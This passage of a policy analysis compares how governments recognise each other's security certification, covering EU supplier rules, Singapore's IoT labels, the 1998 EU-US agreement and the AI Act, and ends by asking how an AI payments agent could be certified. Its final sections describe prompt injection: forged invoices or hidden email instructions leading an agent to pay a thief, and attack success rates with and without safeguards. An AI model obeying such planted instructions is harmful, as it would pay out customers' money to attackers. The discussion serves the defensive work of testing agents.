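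Cost was another concern. A study by SEO Amsterdam Economics estimated that the law could cost Dutch businesses between €290 million and €2.2 billion in its first year. A Netherlands-China business council paid for the study, and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, publicised it in *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026), so both had an interest in a high figure. But the Dutch government's justice minister also raised doubts, telling parliament in June that the criteria were not clear enough and that designating whole countries could have far-reaching economic, legal and geopolitical consequences.

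At the end of November 2026, the member states gave up the power to designate countries, according to Politico reporting summarised in Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). They feared that China would retaliate against their trade. They kept the power to ban equipment from individual companies, such as the Chinese telecom manufacturer Huawei. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* that the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the change, while the Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis argued that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

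The law is not yet final. The European Parliament has to agree to it, and its lead negotiator, Markéta Gregorová, wants tighter supply chain safeguards but also more involvement of member states in identifying risky suppliers (Tar, 2026, *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says*). In February, DLA Piper thought adoption was more likely in 2027 than in 2026.

In the Commission's draft, a link to a designated country was the main test for calling a supplier high-risk, so dropping the country list means legislators need another test. The draft already contained a narrower route for exceptional cases, which allowed a ban on one company's components if they posed a significant non-technical risk in at least three member states. Assessing each company separately requires more evidence and takes longer, but it gives the supplier a specific accusation to answer.

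### What a foreign maker can do about each kind of exception

The exceptions differ most in what they leave open to a foreign maker.

| Basis of the exception | Examples | The maker's options |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Classified information under Article 3; American national security systems | Obtain the buyer's own approval, or sell for other uses |
| Product | Encryption modules in the United States; network equipment in China | Pay for a further evaluation |
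| Place of testing | Indian telecom equipment; Korean government equipment | Repeat the tests locally |
| Source code | India's licence terms of 2010; Indian security cameras | Disclose the code or leave the market |
| Supplier's nationality | Drafts of the European cloud scheme; the Commission's plan for high-risk suppliers | Change owners, win an exemption or leave the market |

Many measures combine several of these. India's telecom rules cover one type of product, require local testing and, since 2021, depend on who the supplier is. Makers can meet the first two requirements with money and time. Local testing costs a large company relatively little, but it can keep a small one out of the market.

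### Security or protection of home industry

Governments have good reason to look beyond the certificate, because products change after evaluation. A supplier under pressure from its government could hide a flaw in a large update like the one for the Palo Alto firewalls, and even a careful laboratory might miss it. A government can reasonably ask who controls the supplier of equipment that runs its national telephone network.

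Some of the same measures also protect domestic companies, whatever their purpose. An ownership limit on cloud providers moves business to European providers even if they are less secure. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal* describes the Commission's plan as trade restrictions within a cybersecurity law, covering 18 critical sectors. The firm advises companies that would be subject to the restrictions, but the description is fair. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) accepts that non-technical risks exist but wants restrictions only where existing EU rules cannot deal with a clearly identified risk.

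Motives are hard to prove, so it is more useful to ask whether a rule fits the danger its government describes. The American encryption requirement fits fairly well. It deals with a fault that buyers cannot see, it applies to domestic makers too, and foreign laboratories can do the tests. Its delays are a real drawback, but they affect American companies as well.

India's insistence on domestic laboratories is harder to justify. The government had reason to worry about hidden functions in imported equipment, but a competent laboratory in Germany can run the same test as one in Bengaluru. India could reply that the supplier's government may influence a foreign laboratory, and that a country without its own laboratories can't judge anyone else's work. This is a serious point, given what Britain could lose by closing its scheme. But India could have built that expertise by retesting a sample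 of products. Korea's rule would be even harder to defend if, as the Americans complain, it exempted products simply because they had a Korean certificate.

Whether makers accept demands for source code depends on who gets to see it. Evaluators read source code at EAL4, and makers accept this because they choose the laboratory and have a contract with it. In China the state chose the laboratories, and makers could not sue effectively if their secrets leaked. A government that only wanted to look for hidden functions could have its experts read the code on the maker's premises without taking a copy. When a government insists on a copy or on technology transfer, as India did in 2010, industrial policy is a more likely explanation.

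Rules based on nationality are the hardest to judge, because the danger may be the supplier's home government. A better product doesn't reduce that risk, so a rule that a supplier can't satisfy by changing its product isn't necessarily protectionist. The breadth of the rule is better evidence of protectionism. Removing a supplier from the core of a mobile network addresses a specific threat of sabotage or espionage. Barring the same supplier from standards committees and certification does much less for security, and it deprives European evaluators of a chance to examine its products.

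The case for examining the supplier is stronger for an AI agent than for a firewall. The vendor of the payments agent would probably run the AI model on its own servers, see the customer's invoices and be able to change the model overnight. Even thorough laboratory testing could not reveal what a foreign government later ordered the vendor to do.

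## Mutual recognition of security labels for consumer devices

Governments have found it easier to recognise each other's security checks for light bulbs and baby monitors than for telecom equipment. Singapore launched a security label for connected household devices in October 2020 and agreed on mutual recognition with Finland in 2021. It has since made similar agreements with Germany, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Japan. The checks behind these labels are mostly simple, and accepting a foreign label for a light bulb is far less risky for a government than letting a foreign supplier into its telephone network.

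### Four levels of checking

Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme at first covered only Wi-Fi routers and smart home hubs, but since January 2021 it has covered all kinds of connected consumer devices. The label shows one to four asterisks, depending on the device's level. The table combines the requirements in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT Publication No. 2 Scheme Specifications* (2025) with the fees in the agency's *CLS(IoT) Updates* (2025).

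| Level | What the maker must meet | Independent checks | Application fee (Singapore dollars) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | No universal default passwords, a way to report flaws, software updates | Review of the maker's declaration | 57 |
| 2 | All mandatory requirements of the European baseline standard | Review of the maker's declaration | 142 |
| 3 | Level 2 plus eight requirements on secure development and maintenance | Automated analysis of the software, taking three to five working days | 633 |
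| 4 | The same as Level 3 | Level 3 analysis plus a penetration test of up to 15 working days | 2,347 |

At Levels 1 and 2, the maker declares that the device meets the requirements and supports each claim with evidence such as screenshots or work instructions. Nobody tests the device. Since April 2025, an approved laboratory has had to review this evidence before the agency does. A reviewer can spot a missing document or an implausible claim, but would probably miss a device that behaves differently from its description.

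At Level 3, a laboratory scans the device's software and phone app for common programming errors, malware, and known flaws in third-party components. It also searches public sources for reported vulnerabilities, but it doesn't have to check whether an attacker could exploit them.

At Level 4, a laboratory attacks the device itself. It runs a prescribed set of tests, sends the device large amounts of random data to try to make it malfunction, and spends at least four days on attacks of its own choice. The device passes if the laboratory finds no critical or significant vulnerability. Laboratories normally leave out advanced methods such as lasers, which evaluators use on European smart cards. The agency accepts that a pass shows resistance only to common and straightforward attacks. It keeps one unit of each Level 4 device so that it can investigate any flaw reported later.

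### The European baseline

Singapore and its partners could compare their labels because they had based them on the same standard, EN 303 645, which the European standards body ETSI published in June 2020. According to Finland's cyber security centre, NCSC-FI, it was the world's first standard for the security of connected consumer devices. Someone from the British cyber security centre helped to write it, as did the Finnish agency Traficom, which ran Finland's label.

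The standard has 14 broad provisions that describe results and leave the method to the maker. A maker must not give every camera the same password, for example, but it can print a different one on each box or make the owner choose one. Two countries can therefore use different forms and procedures and still check for the same results.

A later international standard, ISO/IEC 27404, gives governments a common framework for designing such labels. It makes new schemes easier to compare with existing ones but doesn't oblige any country to accept a foreign label.

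Signify, which makes Philips Hue lights, had both the Finnish and the Singaporean label by May 2021. Finland didn't begin its auditing cooperation with Singapore until that autumn, so the company had probably gone through two separate procedures based on the same standard.

### Which label counts as which

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* sets out the terms of each agreement.

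| Partner | Dates | What the partner's label or rules count as in Singapore | What Singapore's label counts as abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Signed 2021, ended August 2025 | Level 3 | Level 3 or 4 met the Finnish requirements |
| Germany | Signed 2022, new agreement 2024 | Level 2 | Level 2 or above meets the German requirements |
| South Korea | In effect January 2025 | Level 3, for the Korean Basic grade or above | Level 3 or above counts as Basic |
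| United Kingdom | In effect January 2026 | Level 1, after a simplified application | Any level counts as compliance with British law |
| Japan | In effect June 2026 | Level 1, after a simplified application | Any level allows a simplified application |

The governments matched the labels partly by how products were checked. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore explained to consumers that Finland accepted only Levels 3 and 4 of Singapore's label because Finland required independent laboratory tests. South Korea also requires laboratory tests and set the same threshold. Germany's label relies on the manufacturer's own declaration, so it corresponds to Level 2.

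The agreements save makers money as well as time. A device with the Korean Basic grade can get a Level 3 label in Singapore for a fee of 51 Singapore dollars instead of 633, and its maker doesn't have to pay for a second set of laboratory tests.

No partner gives extra recognition for Level 4. Korea treats a camera that has passed a penetration test the same as one whose software a laboratory has only scanned, and Germany treats it the same as one with a reviewed declaration. The CCRA's members made a similar choice when they limited general recognition to EAL2.

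The British agreement has a different kind of effect because the United Kingdom's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act requires makers to meet basic rules on passwords, the reporting of flaws and the period of security updates. These rules closely resemble Singapore's Level 1. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition*, the British authorities treat a device with any Singaporean label as complying with the Act. A voluntary label from one country therefore satisfies a legal duty in another, which a Common Criteria certificate does not do under the CCRA.

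### One camera in Singapore and Japan

Suppose a Singaporean company makes a home security camera with Singapore's Level 4 label and wants the Japanese label, STAR-1. It applies to Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency and shows its Singaporean label. Under the *Memorandum of Cooperation* (2026) between Japan's economy ministry (METI) and the Singaporean agency, Japan treats the camera as a Level 1 product, even though Level 4 requires a penetration test.

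The two governments compared their schemes requirement by requirement and published the result. A Level 1 label fully covers seven of STAR-1's 16 requirements, partly covers three and doesn't cover the other six. The company must therefore send Japan further evidence on nine requirements. It has probably met some of these already in reaching Level 4, so it may be able to reuse documents, but the label alone isn't enough evidence.

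A Japanese company seeking Singapore's label has much less to do, because Japan requires more at its lowest level than Singapore does. Its STAR-1 label fully covers 12 of the 13 requirements for Singapore's Level 1, and the company needs further evidence only on the cryptography that protects software updates. For a home gateway, which connects a household to the internet, it would need evidence on five more points.

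A manufacturer that obtained its Singaporean label through recognition of another country's label may not use it to apply for the German one, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers*. Without this rule, Germany would in effect be accepting Finnish or Korean checks because Singapore had accepted them.

The rule lets each government choose whom to trust, but it makes the system hard to extend. Five countries need ten agreements for every pair to recognise each other directly, and the CCRA's 36 members would need 630. The CCRA avoids this with a single shared agreement and regular inspections, which would be expensive for labels on products such as light bulbs.

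The memorandum is legally as weak as the CCRA. Each side will only "endeavour" to recognise the other's labels, can act against a device that it thinks compromises national security, and can leave on six months' notice. If the two sides disagree about a device and consultation fails, that device loses recognition but the agreement continues, which is a sensible way to keep a small dispute from spreading. They also plan to consult at least once a year about changes to their schemes.

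### How many devices have labels

By July 2022 Singapore had issued 176 labels, 148 of them at Level 1 (Atlantic Council, 2022). Level 1 accounted for 82% of applications, according to slides Singapore presented at a meeting of the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2023). At that time Singapore had agreements only with Finland and Germany, and neither accepted Level 1, so most applications were for labels that no partner would recognise. The British and Japanese agreements were the first to help makers of Level 1 products, because both cover every level.

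Almost half of the applications were for Wi-Fi routers. Singapore requires a label on home routers, so much of the demand came from that rule rather than from shoppers comparing security levels. The required level is due to rise from 1 to 2 by the end of 2027, according to Eleos Compliance's *Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers*.

Finland's label was entirely voluntary and harder to earn, and only nine products received it in just under 18 months. Electronic Specifier's *The new cyber security label* reports that Traficom also had trouble deciding which products qualified. Traficom would label a smart television or a baby monitor, but not a general-purpose device such as a computer or smartphone. A baby monitor does a few things that its maker can list in advance, while a computer's security depends largely on what its owner installs.

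The partners are also a narrow group. Singapore's specifications describe the countries it hopes to work with as "like-minded", and all five that signed are allies of the United States. Their agreements show that friendly governments can compare requirements efficiently, but they don't show whether rival governments could do the same.

New laws can also make a label redundant. Finland closed its scheme, and its agreement with Singapore ended on 1 August 2025, probably because of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which makes security requirements a condition of selling connected products anywhere in the Union. Digital Watch's *Finland implements national framework for EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that products must comply from 11 December 2027. Germany can go on recognising Singapore's label, but it cannot waive EU law, so a camera with that label will still have to meet the Act to be sold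 there.

### The delayed American label

The United States announced its own voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in July 2023. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees it, but private organisations are to award the labels. One of them, the lead administrator, recommends the standards and tests. The FCC first gave that job to UL Solutions, an American testing company.

In June 2025 the FCC paused the programme because UL Solutions had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and testing sites in China, according to Neenan (2026). The company stepped down in December. The FCC's suspicion fell on a tester, whereas European legislators had directed theirs at suppliers. The same objection could apply to other international laboratories, because testing companies need offices near the factories they serve and many makers of household devices manufacture in China.

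In April 2026 the FCC chose the non-profit ioXt Alliance to replace UL Solutions. FCC staff were still reviewing UL Solutions' recommendations at the time, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026). In October the commission asked for public comments on how to run the programme. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* explains that the security requirements, the tests and the public register of products remain unsettled. The commissioner in charge, Olivia Trusty, wants labels on products in 2027.

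The FCC is considering whether to make manufacturers renew the Cyber Trust Mark label every three years, and whether to require more frequent checks on baby monitors, security cameras and children's products. It will take comments until 23 December, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026).

American and EU officials agreed in January 2024 to work towards mutual recognition for connected devices. But until the FCC decides what the American label requires, foreign governments cannot compare it with their own labels in the way Japan and Singapore compared theirs.

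### What a baseline would show about an AI agent

Two governments could write a similar baseline for AI agents. It might require the vendor of the payments agent to give every customer separate access keys, publish a contact for reporting flaws, state how long it will support each version, and keep a record of every payment. The vendor could document this in a short file, and officials in another country could compare these requirements with their own in a few weeks.

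Knowing whether a vendor meets such requirements would help the manufacturer buying the agent, because a vendor that cannot meet them is unlikely to handle harder problems well. But an agent could meet every requirement and still pay a thief who emails a false invoice. Testers can learn how easily that happens only by attacking the agent freely, as laboratories do with devices at Level 4, and Singapore's partners give no additional credit for that kind of test.

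An agent is also more like the computers that Finland refused to label than like a light bulb. The same agent may only read invoices for one customer but have access to another customer's bank account. A product label could not cover both situations equally well, even if the vendor never changed the model.

A recognised baseline would still save the vendor from answering the same routine questions in every country. The manufacturer could accept those answers and spend its own money on testing the agent with forged invoices and the permissions it plans to grant.

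## Recognition of testing bodies between the European Union and the United States

Under a treaty the European Union and the United States have had since 1998, an American testing company can check a wireless baby monitor against European law, and the EU accepts the result. This requires less than recognising a foreign label or certificate, which means accepting another government's judgement based on that government's requirements. The treaty lets the two sides keep different rules, so it could be a model for AI agents, because the EU regulates AI by law while the United States relies mostly on voluntary commitments.

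### How the 1998 agreement works

Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, describe the general principle of mutual recognition as a transfer of authority from the importing country to the exporting one. The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) transfers much less authority, because each side accepts the other's test results only as evidence that a product meets the importer's own requirements. Article 4 says the agreement does not mean that either side accepts the other's standards or technical regulations.

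The baby monitor's maker therefore still has to build it to European rules, but no longer risks having a European laboratory reject it over a small difference in method.

NIST's *U.S.-EU MRA and the U.S.–EEA EFTA States Mutual Recognition Agreements* explains how an American testing company becomes a notified body, the EU's term for a conformity assessment body that can carry out the outside checks required by EU law. The company first needs accreditation from one of two American organisations, then applies to NIST, which checks it against the European requirements and nominates it to the European Commission. If the Commission agrees, the company becomes a notified body, and NIST continues to monitor it. European companies can apply through their own authorities and the Commission to test or certify equipment for the FCC.

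Each side, as importer, has 60 days to confirm or oppose a testing body the other proposes, and can keep it off the list by presenting documented evidence that it is not competent. It can also challenge a body already on the list. If the joint committees do not settle the matter within about 20 days, the challenger can have the body suspended. Results from before the suspension normally remain valid. A suspension affects one testing company, whereas a similar dispute in the CCRA would involve a country's only certification body.

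Both governments also keep their powers over the products themselves. A regulator can ban or recall a baby monitor that a listed body has passed, as long as it explains its reasons to the other side within 15 days.

Consumer groups still disliked the arrangement. The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a coalition of American and European consumer organisations, called it unacceptable to shift a regulator's duties to private entities in another country, as the annex on medical devices did. It warned that looser oversight would help companies evade the rules. The concern is reasonable, because NIST supervises the American testing companies but European consumers suffer if those companies are careless. The treaty addresses this through regular audits by the exporting side, which the importing side can join only if both sides agree.

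### Why half the sectors failed

The treaty has a general part and six annexes, one for each sector. Negotiating them took four years. The OECD's *Contribution of mutual recognition to IRC*, a study of international regulatory cooperation, found that only three of the six became operational. Those three covered about a fifth of the trade the negotiators had hoped to include.

| Sector | American regulator | What happened |
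|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | FCC | Still works |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (interference between devices) | FCC | Still works |
| Recreational boats | Coast Guard | Worked until 2006 |
| Electrical safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Never worked; the EU suspended it in 2003 |
| Medical devices | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Never worked |
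| Factory inspections for medicines | FDA | Failed at first; later revived |

Technical difficulty does not explain the pattern, because governments failed to agree in electrical safety even though the sector had well-developed international standards and its laboratories already cooperated. The OECD describes a scheme with 57 participating members in which testing organisations accept one another's reports on electrical products.

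The obstacle was OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. Under the treaty, it was supposed to rely on European authorities' inspections of European laboratories. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) says that the United States did not follow the agreed procedures for recognising those laboratories and that "numerous consultations" produced no solution. The EU then suspended its obligations under the annex.

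That is the EU's account. OSHA had an understandable reason to resist, because it would have had to answer for an electrocuted worker even if a European authority had approved the laboratory. The OECD also points to a difference between the two governments. The European Commission handles both trade policy and internal market rules, so its negotiators could commit to changes in how products are checked. American trade negotiators were making promises on behalf of agencies that were used to controlling these checks themselves.

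The FDA was similarly cautious. The negotiators left high-risk products out of the medical device annex, but the agency would not change its approach even for low-risk ones. The annex on medicines covered only reports of factory inspections, and at first the FDA would not rely on those either. The regulators did learn to trust each other's inspectors, but it took nearly two decades from the original annex. The two sides brought in a revised version in 2017 and later extended it to veterinary medicines, as IEU Monitoring reports.

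The annex on boats failed because the EU extended its rules from safety to matters such as emissions, and the annex no longer matched the law.

The OECD concludes from these cases that recognition of testing bodies is easiest where regulation is light, but also least necessary there, because regulators could let makers declare that their products comply. Recognition would save much more under heavy regulation, but regulators won't accept it until they have brought their systems closer together. Telecommunications equipment was a favourable case between these extremes because the tests were well defined and models became outdated too quickly for makers to wait for each country's laboratories in turn.

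The two sides went further for marine equipment. Under a separate agreement described in the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Mutual Recognition Agreements*, a manufacturer can sell in several markets by meeting one set of rules. This is possible because both sides base their requirements on those of the International Maritime Organization. No comparable body of binding international rules exists for AI.

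### The cybersecurity promise of August 2025

On 21 August 2025 the European Union and the United States published a framework for a trade deal, mostly about tariffs. Point 13 of the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025) makes two commitments on testing bodies.

The EU reaffirmed that American bodies can become notified bodies, which assess products for the European market, for all essential requirements of the Radio Equipment Directive, "including cybersecurity". The directive is the European law on wireless products, such as baby monitors. This route already existed, but confirming it was useful because the directive's cybersecurity requirements had begun to apply three weeks earlier. They cover the protection of networks, personal data and privacy, and protection from fraud. By late September 2025, NIST had a checklist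 for assessing American applicants on these requirements.

Under the other, weaker commitment, the two sides "will commit to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity". In the statement, they gave no deadline or list of products and did not specify whether the agreement would cover testing bodies, certificates or whole sets of rules.

The EU adopted its legislation for the tariff part of the deal in June 2026, but the cybersecurity part lagged behind. In May, nine months after the promise, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) said there was an "urgent need to start working" on the cybersecurity agreement, and in June it was still asking for a work programme. On 22 July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and BusinessEurope's *Joint Statement* (2026) called for mutual recognition of standards in general and welcomed a new technology dialogue that would include AI governance, but did not mention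 a cybersecurity agreement.

On its page *The EU-US trade deal*, updated on 27 July, the Commission said that the EU had fully implemented its main commitments. It listed work in progress on minerals, energy, aircraft and a Digital Dialogue, but not on cybersecurity recognition. As of late 2026, neither side appears to have announced the start of negotiations.

Politics probably explains much of the delay. Table.Media's *Digital Regulation* (2026) reported in April that Brussels was negotiating the Digital Dialogue while insisting that its digital rules were not negotiable. In May, after progress on tariffs, the US Trade Representative's office said the EU also had to deal with non-tariff barriers, according to Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026). In *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, Scott (2026) describes the White House's unsuccessful attempt to annex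 Greenland in early 2026 as a turning point for European officials, and argues that distrust now hampers work even on technical subjects, although the two sides' AI policies have been moving closer. In September, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, also played down the gap between EU and US rules.

The promise also depends on an unstable deal. The EU can withdraw its tariff concessions if the United States does not lower its tariffs on certain steel and aluminium products by the end of 2026, and the whole arrangement expires in 2029 unless the EU renews it. A dispute over steel tariffs could therefore prevent talks on recognising testing laboratories.

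### The industry's plan for a first step

DIGITALEUROPE's *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026) proposes first steps for the two governments. The association represents companies that pay for duplicate tests, so it has an interest in reducing them. But its plan is modest and takes account of what went wrong after 1998.

The European Union and the United States would start with recognition of testing bodies in a few clearly defined product categories. For each category, they would compare their security requirements, test methods, documents and duties to handle vulnerabilities. They would then decide which evidence companies could reuse, such as test reports or technical files, and set conditions for accrediting, supervising and removing testing bodies. Laboratories and accreditation bodies would take part from the beginning. The two governments would consider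 certification schemes, possibly including those for cloud services, only later.

DIGITALEUROPE proposes radio equipment for the pilot because the 1998 treaty already covers it. Even if the pilot failed, the governments would have a detailed list of where their requirements differ. The association also wants to keep this work separate from wider disputes about digital policy, so that one over social media, for instance, would not stop it.

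The pilot has little time because the Radio Equipment Directive's cybersecurity requirements expire on 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act replaces them. The standards behind them will be reused under the new law, so laboratories would not have to start again. But the 1998 annex was written for telecommunications equipment, so the governments would probably have to extend it before American bodies could assess the much wider range of products the Act covers.

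The exchange would also be uneven. The EU's requirements are compulsory, so an American notified body would have customers from the first day. The nearest equivalent for a European laboratory would be testing products for the US Cyber Trust Mark, which is voluntary. DIGITALEUROPE suggests comparing the two systems by the security they achieve, but that comparison will have to wait until the FCC settles the American requirements.

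The plan does not propose recognising assessments of AI agents. It mentions AI mainly as a subject for a revived EU-US Cyber Dialogue, where officials could discuss who should have access to models that are good at finding vulnerabilities.

### What the EU's AI Act offers foreign testing bodies

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows a body established outside the EU to do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the Union. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, such as independence and technical competence, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Under Recital 127, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the Commission should "actively explore possible international instruments" and in particular pursue mutual recognition agreements.

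These terms are looser than those of the EUCC, which also requires the foreign country to have a supervisory authority that can impose penalties. But no country appears to have concluded an agreement under Article 39. The 1998 treaty is no substitute, because none of its six annexes covers AI as such, and the closest one, on medical devices, never worked.

An agreement would matter only for AI systems that need an outside assessment, and few agents do. The EU AI Act classifies systems mainly by use and has no separate category for agents. It reserves its strictest product requirements for "high-risk" uses, and even most providers of high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves.

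| What the agent does | Likely status under the AI Act | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a manufacturer's invoices | Not high-risk | Nobody has to |
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk | The provider |
| Identifies people on security cameras by their faces | High-risk | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Controls a safety function in a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk | A notified body, as part of the device's assessment |

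The payments agent could fall outside the high-risk rules even though it could lose a company's money. Its underlying AI model may be subject to separate duties for general-purpose models, including security duties for the most capable ones, but these do not require assessment by a notified body either. An American testing body with full European recognition would therefore have no mandatory assessments to perform for such agents.

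The third row of the table depends on harmonised standards, which turn the law's general requirements into technical ones. If a provider follows them, its system is presumed to comply. The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour, which would include prompt injection, but it does not specify how a laboratory should test for this. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for supplying the standards. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered providers' quality management and did not address attacks.

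The delay affected the law's timetable. Under the Act as adopted, most high-risk requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital laws (GMF, *TransatlanTech Insider*, 2025). The proposal tied the start date to the availability of standards, but the rules would apply no later than 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Later dates would give testing bodies more time to prepare but postpone demand for their work.

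### Whether the route suits AI agents

Recognising testing bodies is an advantage for products that change as quickly as agents, because a recognised body keeps its status when the product changes. It could test each new version close to the vendor's engineers and send the results to Europe. Telecommunications companies valued the 1998 treaty for much the same reason.

Recognizing each other's testing bodies also avoids the hardest political problem, because it would not require the United States to adopt the AI Act or the EU to accept American policy on AI. A government that refuses to regulate agents can still certify that a laboratory on its territory is competent to test them.

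Recognition requires someone to judge whether a laboratory is competent. For radio equipment, NIST can use a checklist tied to published European requirements, but it could not yet use a similar checklist to judge whether a company is good at attacking AI agents. Two laboratories could try different malicious emails on the same agent and reach opposite results, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake. Under the 1998 treaty, the EU would need documented evidence to keep an incompetent body off the list, and it would struggle to produce any without an agreed test method.

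The EU could insist, as OSHA did, on inspecting the foreign laboratories itself. That would be reasonable for a new kind of test, but it would remove much of the benefit of recognition. A slower alternative, based on the experience with medicines, is for each side's inspectors to observe the other's at work until they are willing to rely on them. That process took two decades for medicines, and agents may change too much in that time for the same pace to work.

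The EU could recognise American testing bodies because it needs their skills, even though European rules are compulsory and American ones are voluntary, and even if European bodies gain little in return. Many of the companies that build the most capable agents are American, and testers near them may know the products best. But a trade negotiator has to show what Europe received, and the audits that leading American AI companies have promised are voluntary. European testing companies would face new competitors at home without a guaranteed market abroad.

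If American federal agencies required a security test before buying an agent, European laboratories could offer to perform that test in return. The test would have to be specified in enough detail for a foreign laboratory to perform it, and the agencies would have to accept results from abroad. Officials could then negotiate an annex limited to that use and to a named product category, as they did for telecommunications.

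Companies don't have to wait for such an annex. A large American testing company can set up a European subsidiary, which can apply to become a notified body. The AI Act also lets notified bodies subcontract parts of an assessment, with the provider's consent, to organisations that meet the same requirements. A European body could probably hire an American laboratory to attack an agent and then judge the results itself. The EU would keep control of the decision, and its officials would learn which American laboratories do good work before signing a treaty that required the EU to trust any of them.

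## What a certificate for an AI agent could cover

Before a laboratory can test the payments agent, the vendor has to write a security target. A first draft might contain four claims:

- Each customer has separate access keys.
- The agent keeps a record of every payment and the invoice behind it.
- The agent pays only into bank accounts that the customer has approved.
- The agent does not obey instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email or invoice.

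A laboratory could check the keys and the records much as Leidos checked the firewall's functions. The claim about approved accounts is just as easy to check if ordinary software blocks every other payment, but not if the only safeguard is an instruction to the model. The claim about hidden instructions probably matters most to the customer, but no laboratory can fully confirm it, because it depends on how the model responds to emails that nobody has written yet.

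### Where to draw the boundary

The vendor must also decide which parts belong to the target of evaluation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, the agent (the model with its memory, tools and controlling software) and the deployed system, which also includes other agents and the people who work with them. The payments agent's vendor could choose among at least five boundaries, each including everything in the row above.

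| Outermost part inside the boundary | What a laboratory could test | What the certificate would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How often it obeys instructions hidden in sample emails | Filters that stop such emails, and the damage a misled model could do |
| The surrounding software | Whether the vendor's filters and standing instructions help | The database and the connection to the bank |
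| The tools | Whether a malicious email can lead to a payment from a test account | How much a real customer lets the agent spend |
| The permissions | Whether the agent can exceed the rights it has | Changes that the customer's administrator makes later |
| The operator's settings | One customer's complete system | Every other customer's system |

Test results can differ greatly depending on whether a certificate covers the model alone or the model with its protective software. According to VentureBeat, protective software from Meta cut the success rate of attacks on a public set of 97 tasks from 17.6% to 1.75%. A certificate for the model alone would reflect the 17.6% rate, even for a customer whose protective software lowered it to 1.75%. VentureBeat also found that one model's published attack success rates ranged from 0% to 78.6%, depending on where it was used.

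A certificate for an AI agent would have to name the safeguards as well as the model, because a developer can sell one model with different sets of safeguards, as Anthropic does under the names Fable and Mythos. Developers also do not always test a model with the safeguards they sell it with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that the company applies in production.

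A narrow boundary makes it easy to overstate what a certificate covers, but the widest boundaries would require evidence about a bank's systems, which the vendor does not control. A workable compromise is to certify the model, the vendor's software and a stated maximum set of permissions, and to test them with a dummy database and a dummy bank. The customer would then have to keep its own settings within that maximum, just as the Dutch ministry has to configure its firewall according to the guidance.

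### Changes the customer cannot see

The payments agent runs on the vendor's servers, so its customers normally get each new version whether they want it or not, unlike the owner of a firewall, who decides when to install an update. Patel points out that such a service has no customer-side configuration that an evaluator could specify and the customer could maintain. If the vendor releases software every week, an evaluation that takes several months will certify a version that is no longer in use.

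The models that agents run on also change quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) appeared in September, two months after the release of Opus 5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November, ten weeks after version 5.1. A vendor that builds its agent on another company's model may have little say over when that company retires the old version.

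An agent's behaviour can also change while its underlying model stays the same. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that it had largely dealt with some child safety problems by updating the standing instructions its model receives on claude.ai. The same month, it planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to certain requests about AI development without telling the user at the time. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours of a strong public reaction. Anthropic had disclosed the plan in its documentation, but customers could not have seen when it affected an answer.

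An agent with memory changes even if the vendor does nothing. Suppose the payments agent remembers from an earlier email that a supplier has moved to a new bank. It may then treat the next invoice differently, even though no version number has changed since the test. Richard and colleagues explain that current practice calls for new tests only after a declared change, so nothing would trigger a retest of this agent. The vendor could freeze the agent's memory, but customers may have bought it because it learns their suppliers' habits.

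The American scheme could extend the Palo Alto certificate because the vendor could list its changes. A vendor that retrains a model cannot produce such a list, since training can change the model's behaviour in unintended ways.

### Behaviour that no list covers

Common Criteria tests work well on things an evaluator can list, such as a firewall's encryption methods. Patel thinks it is unclear what a security requirement for a learned component should state, or what a prescribed test of such a component would look like.

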